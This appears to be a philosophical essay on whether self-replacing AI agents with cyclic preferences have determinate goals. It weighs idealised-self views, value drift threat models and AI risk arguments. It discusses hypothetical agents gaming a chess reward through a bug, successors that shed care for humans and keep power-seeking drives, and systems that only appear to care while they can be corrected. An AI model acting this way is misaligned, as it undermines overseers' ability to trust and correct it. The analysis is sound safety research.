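In the three-design cycle, b beats a, c beats b, and a beats c. Suppose the agent starts as a, and its developer has announced that it will consider b, then c, and no other successors. Anyone who knows this schedule and the agent's comparisons can predict that it will end as c. But the comparisons don't favour c over both other designs, and considering c before b would leave the agent as b.

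The three claims come apart in other ways too. The table assumes that every design comes up at some point.

| Agent | Are its present goals clear? | Do they settle the endpoint? | Can an observer predict the endpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks c over b over a, but nobody else knows this | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has a cycle among a, b and c, but prefers e to all three | Only in part | Yes | Yes |
| Wants to win at chess, but would use a bug to make every position count as perfect | Yes | No | Only by predicting whether it finds the bug |
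| Has the three-design cycle and a known schedule | Disputed | No | Yes |

The fact that many endpoints are reachable therefore does not show that the agent's current final goals are indeterminate. The entry in the last row is disputed because there are at least four plausible views of what the cyclic agent values.

### Does nothing in the agent favour one path?

On the simplest view, the agent's goals are indeterminate because nothing about the agent favours one path over another. Grace's claim that an agent with two prices for an apple implicitly values everything equally would be an extreme case.

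Philosophers have debated a similar problem about people. According to *idealising subjectivism*, what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of that person would want, such as a fully informed version who had thought it through. The best-known reason for idealising comes from Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, when it is actually petrol. What he would want if he knew the truth seems a better guide to what he should do than his actual desire.

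An idealised self is a kind of successor, and critics of defining a person's values by their idealised self point out that this self can depend on the agenda, here the order of experiences. A person who spends a year in a monastery and then a year on a trading floor may end up with different values than if they had done the two in reverse order. If so, "what this person would value after all relevant experience" doesn't describe a single set of values.

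Joshua Gert suggested in 2018 that theories based on desires should leave fewer choices open than theories based on objective values, because a person's desires plausibly share a single kind of strength. Critics reply that idealising a person's desires can also add options. Information removes the desire to drink the petrol, but it creates desires for things the person had never heard of. A woman who cares about nature, her family and interesting work might, if fully informed, be equally drawn to life as a conservationist, a climate scientist or an investor in clean energy. She might even be drawn to sabotaging power stations. Either one idealised self finds several of these lives equally good, or she has several idealised selves who disagree. In both cases, her present values don't determine which of these lives to choose.

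More facts will not necessarily resolve such conflicts. If a person cannot work out what to want for its own sake from what she knows now, it is unclear why she could if she knew everything. The facts also do not establish that any one way of reflecting is best. A scientist can justify preferring simple theories by arguing that the truth is often simple, but idealising subjectivism holds that there is no independent truth about values for reflection to discover.

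We could settle the question using the agent's own views about how to reflect, but she may be divided about that too. Relying on her present views also assumes that they are correct. We could use her idealised views instead, but we can't find out what those are until we know how to idealise her.

An idealised self's approval of the process that produced it isn't enough to justify that process. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing, since it led to more paperclips. Likewise, each self-approving successor prefers itself to every available alternative, so its self-approval gives us no reason to think that it, rather than another self-approving successor, has the goals the original agent was committed to.

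Philosophers have considered several ways to choose among idealised selves, and we can test them on the three-design cycle. Reversing any one of its comparisons removes the cycle, so there are three possible coherent successors, with the rankings c b a, b a c and a c b.

We might choose the successor most similar to the original agent. But each differs from it in exactly one comparison, so they tie.

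Letting the successors vote doesn't single out one design. Their rankings match those of Condorcet's three voters, so a majority vote brings back the cycle. Giving two points for a first place and one for a second leaves every design tied at three points.

We might instead let the actual agent decide which idealised self to trust. This has some appeal for people, who ask themselves what sort of person they want to become. But it gives a definite answer only if the actual agent would make a definite choice, and our agent runs into the same cycle if it compares the candidates in pairs.

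The cyclic agent's goals therefore seem indeterminate if its three pairwise comparisons are all there is to know about it. But one preference might be much weaker than the other two, or the agent might pick c every time it sees all three designs together. Pairwise comparisons leave these facts out. Order dependence shows that the comparisons do not determine an endpoint, but other facts about the agent still might.

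Some philosophers respond to the indeterminacy by saying that a person who chooses among idealised selves creates an ideal rather than discovering one that already existed. On this view, an agent with the three-design cycle could acquire determinate goals by committing itself to them. But if it commits itself to whichever design it happens to hold when it gets the chance, the agenda still determines what it creates.

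### What do all the endpoints have in common?

A more moderate view is that the agent's goals are determinate in the respects that all reachable endpoints share and indeterminate in all others.

Suppose an agent can become any of four designs. Designs a, b and c form the usual cycle, and all three beat d. The table lists what each design values for its own sake.

| Design | Accurate answers | Privacy | Saving energy | Praise from users |
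|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| b | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| c | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| d | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The top cycle is a, b and c, so if every design comes up at least once, the agent ends as one of these three. It will then value accurate answers but not praise, whatever the order of proposals. It may or may not value privacy, and it may or may not value saving energy, but it will value at least one of them.

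Some philosophers treat vague words in the same way. We can't say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but a man with none is bald wherever we reasonably draw the line. Similarly, a person's possible idealised selves may disagree about many things, but if none of them would want to spend a lifetime eating bricks, doing so would be a mistake for that person.

This view explains why a confined cycle leaves so much of an agent's character intact. But what the endpoints share depends on which candidates are available. Suppose someone invents a fifth design, f, which values only praise. It loses to b, c and d but beats a. The agent can now go from a to f, and from f back to b or c, so f joins the top cycle. Because f doesn't value accurate answers, that goal is no longer settled, even though none of the agent's earlier comparisons has changed.

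If facts about the agent alone must settle its goals, we should presumably consider every design it could be offered, not just those that exist. The endpoints may then have almost nothing in common. In McKelvey's setting, any point in the space can be an endpoint, so the endpoints share only what all points share.

The view also confuses the agent's present goals with its future ones. An agent that starts as d cares about energy and praise. If every design comes up, it is certain to end up valuing accurate answers, so the shared feature describes only its future goals.

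In the four-successor example, the agent went from c to d even though all three of its criteria ranked c above d. Its preference for c over d seems settled, since c comes out ahead however we weigh the criteria. But both designs are in the top cycle, so a test based only on reachable endpoints would classify that preference as unsettled. This suggests that the problem is sometimes how the agent replaces itself rather than its goals.

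### When the procedure distorts the goals

Suppose that agent's programmers gave it the explicit final goal of getting the highest possible total score on its three criteria. A design scores 4 points for ranking first on a criterion, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for fourth.

| Design held | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| b | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
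| a | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| d | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The agent uses the total in all its ordinary decisions, but when it considers a replacement, it saves time by counting how many criteria favour the candidate. It then accepts b, a and d in turn, losing a point each time and going from the best design to the worst.

This agent's goal was determinate throughout. The cycle comes from the shortcut, and we can read the goal in the agent's program without watching the agent replace itself. The agent's behaviour is evidence of what it wants but does not determine what it wants. We also don't need to choose a method of idealisation, because we can give the agent more information or faster hardware and check that the written goal stays the same.

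Even here, a line of code is a goal only if it guides the agent's decisions. If the agent never used the total, that line would be evidence of what the programmers intended, but not of what the agent wants. If the agent used the total for half its decisions and counted criteria for the other half, it would be hard to say which was the goal and which was the distortion.

It is harder to tell whether most other agents have determinate final goals. As far as we know, the human brain has no separate place that stores a list of final goals. Developers do not write a utility function into a language model either. They can fit one to the model's choices, but the method that Mazeika and colleagues used produces a ranking even when the choices contain cycles, so the fit does not show that the model already had that ranking.

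Other evidence could support the distortion view for such agents. The cycles might disappear when the agent has more time or better information, as DeepSeek's inconsistent answers about Denver presumably would if the model were given the city's population. Agreement between different ways of correcting the agent would be more telling. If they all lead to the same ranking, that ranking was probably guiding the agent's choices all along. If the result depends on which comparison we ask the agent to reconsider first, its goals look indeterminate. GPT-4's willingness to remove its cycles among cards is compatible with either conclusion, because a model can treat a cycle as a mistake without having a settled view about how to fix it.

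### Does approval make the endpoint the agent's own?

On the remaining view, the goals the agent ends up with are its own if it approved every step, even if its original goals didn't determine them, much as a person's adult values are their own even though they once held different ones.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012) put forward a cautious version of this hope in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He tried to specify a goal for an AI system precisely but indirectly, through a process that would work out what to value. He did not think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but every earlier precise specification he knew of would obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without any caveats.

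In a later discussion of idealised values, Christiano agreed that we shouldn't accept just any idealised self that approves of itself. He hoped to avoid this problem by taking small steps, with the self at each step approving the next. For example, we might trust a version of ourselves that no longer faced extinction or destructive conflict to choose the following step better than we could. He thought the simplest version of this would lose its value once we had fixed the most obvious and urgent problems. He also warned that even the early steps involve value judgements, since a person has conflicting desires and a step can shift the balance between them.

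The path from c to d is a difficult test for any view on which approving each step is enough to make the result the agent's own choice. The agent approves each step using the same three criteria, but all three rank c above d. On such a view, the agent has chosen something it would have refused if asked directly. A defender has to explain why the chain of approvals should count for more than the direct comparison, when both use the same criteria.

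One remedy is to require that the starting agent also prefer the endpoint to itself. From c, only b passes this test, so the agent cannot end up as d. But if an agent starts below a three-member cycle and prefers all three members to its present design, all three pass, and the order of proposals still determines which one it becomes.

Another remedy is to allow only steps that improve the agent on every criterion. If each successor is better than its predecessor on every criterion, the last is also better than the first on every criterion, so the agent can never reach a design that its original criteria reject. This matches the early part of Christiano's process, where the improvements are obvious. However, the agent soon runs out of permitted steps. Among our four designs, the only permitted step is from d to c, and the conflict among a, b and c remains.

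Keeping the steps small doesn't help by itself. When the triangle of ideal points moved with the agent, short steps eventually took it so far that it rejected its original design on all three of its new criteria.

When each successor judges the next, the starting agent's disapproval may also be less decisive, because the starting agent may be ignorant or prejudiced. Many people once thought slavery was acceptable, and we don't reject later views just because those people would have disliked them. But the successor's approval isn't decisive either. A generous woman might become thoroughly selfish if she read a certain novel. Afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes, though her present self might reasonably call the change brainwashing.

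One possible way to tell persuasion from manipulation is to ask whether the influence would have worked regardless of its content. An orator who can convince an audience of anything gives it no reason to believe what he says. But most people become attached to the town they grow up in, whichever town it is, and we usually consider that attachment their own. The test also misses influences that work because of their content, like the novel.

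With a self-replacing agent, we can at least ask who arranged the path. Imagine two copies of our agent that both start as c. One is offered only b and stays there, while a proposer who wants d leads the other through b and a to d. Both copies approved every replacement. We can accept that the second copy now has d's goals and that they are its own. But this doesn't show that the original agent wanted to become d, and here we have good evidence that it did not.

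### What follows for AI risk

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlines the standard argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. The argument begins with three reasons to expect such systems to be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is useful, for example economically. Training may produce it unintentionally. Pressure towards coherence may also make a partly goal-directed system more goal-directed over time.

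An agent under pressure to become coherent may well do so, but agenda dependence means that this pressure doesn't determine which coherent goals it will end up with. In the lock-in example, the same cyclic agent could end with any of three sets of goals. Armstrong likewise expects the result to depend on the agent's limits and on its preferences about how to reform.

The source of the pressure may also matter. Grace describes pressure from the agent itself, from whatever produces the agent, and from competition. An agent repairing itself might give up its weakest preference. A developer would probably choose the repair that customers liked, and competition would favour whichever coherent version was best at gaining resources. The same incoherent system could end up with different goals in each case.

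### Could we still predict what the endpoints share?

We may not need to know which endpoint an AI system will reach if all the likely ones share a dangerous feature. *Value drift threat models* makes this kind of argument about a hypothetical, highly capable system whose training has left it with a thousand "shards of desire" (separate learned drives), one of which happens to be care for humans. The system builds a successor because its drives to build tools and to think about its own thinking have always been useful.

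The successor has some of the same drives as the system that built it, some altered ones, and a few new ones, such as concern for that system. It then builds its own successor, and after many rounds only the drives that survive every replacement are left. The author expects these to include seeking power, building tools and increasing intelligence, since the environment rewards all of them. Care for humans would probably not survive, because each successor would understand it differently and, once the systems became powerful enough, nothing outside them would reliably push them back towards it.

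According to the argument, an agent's successors might lose some of its drives for several reasons. An agent may use only some of its values when it designs a successor, just as people who care about fun often leave it out when they write moral philosophy. Some values may also depend on a particular way of thinking and disappear when it changes.

A few drives may also be much stronger than the rest. Suppose the second strongest of the thousand has half the influence of the strongest, the third has a third, and so on. The 24 strongest then have more influence than the other 976 combined. If those 24 determine what the successor is like and none of them favors preserving the others, most of what the agent values could vanish in one replacement.

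The argument is most persuasive in its distinction between power and care. A system with a faulty idea of how to gain resources will tend to fail and can learn from the failure, whereas a very powerful system with a faulty idea of human welfare might never discover the error. But while people can still reject or correct a system, it is rewarded for caring about what they want, or at least appearing to.

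The argument is weaker on how the drives get lost. If an agent can predict what a successor will value, it has a reason to refuse one that lacks something it cares about, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would. The author allows that a system might notice the drift and stop it. But it might also mistake the drift for moral progress, or be unable to stop, like a heroin addict trying to quit.

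Much depends on whether later systems get better at preserving their values. If care for humans has a 10% chance of disappearing at every replacement, it has only about a 12% chance of surviving twenty replacements. But if the chance of losing it is 10% at the first replacement and halves each time after that, it has about an 81% chance of surviving any number of replacements. The argument requires losses to continue at a substantial rate but does not establish that they do.

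A drive that the environment rewards will not necessarily be present at every endpoint either. With pairwise approval, the agent's comparisons determine which designs it can reach. If it rejects every power-seeking candidate, it will not become power-seeking, however useful power would be. Less scrupulous agents could still outcompete it, but that would affect whether it survives rather than which design it ends up with.

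Finally, an agent may seek resources only as a means to its final goal. A system devoted to curing diseases would also seek money and computers. If every endpoint seeks resources, that is a reason for caution, especially if the systems are hard to stop, but it does not show that they all have goals hostile to people.

The author describes these examples as things that could go wrong and would not be surprised if none of them happened. One reader also pointed out that a rapid and permanent change of environment can be enough to make existing values drift somewhere strange, even without any replacement.

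### Harder to trust, or less likely to have one goal?

If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that messy goals make AI systems harder to trust. Its *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* points out that humans sometimes change even what seem to be their final goals after hearing an argument, and argues that by default AI systems would not modify themselves in the way we want. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* adds that a system's preferences about its own preferences are no more likely to be kind than its other preferences. Even if engineers gave a system some partly humane goals, it might decide after brief reflection that it would rather have others.

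This worry applies even if the system has no hidden bad goals at the start. Lucassen and colleagues note that when people say training has made a model more aligned, they usually mean that it is friendly more often and that testers have to work harder to make it misbehave, not that they know where it would end up after reflecting on its values for a long time. If many endpoints are reachable, good behaviour today is weak evidence about which one the model will reach. Testing each successor before it takes over would give better evidence, provided that people can still refuse it.

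The same facts could also be read as less alarming, because many accounts of catastrophe involve a system that pursues one goal consistently for a long time. An agent with a large cycle might never settle on such a goal, and might undo its own earlier work. If the pressure towards coherence is weak, as AI Impacts suggests it may be, the agent could continue this way for a long time. The prediction of a single unified goal would then need support from the other reasons on Grace's list.

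These conclusions are compatible, since a system can be both unreliable and unlikely to pursue a single goal. How reassuring the second point is depends on what the reachable designs would do. A system that alternates between three harmful projects may do less damage than one that pursues any of them without interruption, but it could still do something irreversible while pursuing one of them. If most of the likely endpoints are harmless, a reachable dangerous one matters mainly when someone has the means and motive to lead the system there.

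Agenda dependence could also make a system easier to correct. A coherent agent with the wrong goals has a reason to refuse a successor with the right ones, but a cyclic agent may accept that successor if the developers find a sequence of proposals that leads to it. The developers would then need to stop further replacements or control who can propose them, because later proposals may lead the system away from the right goals again.
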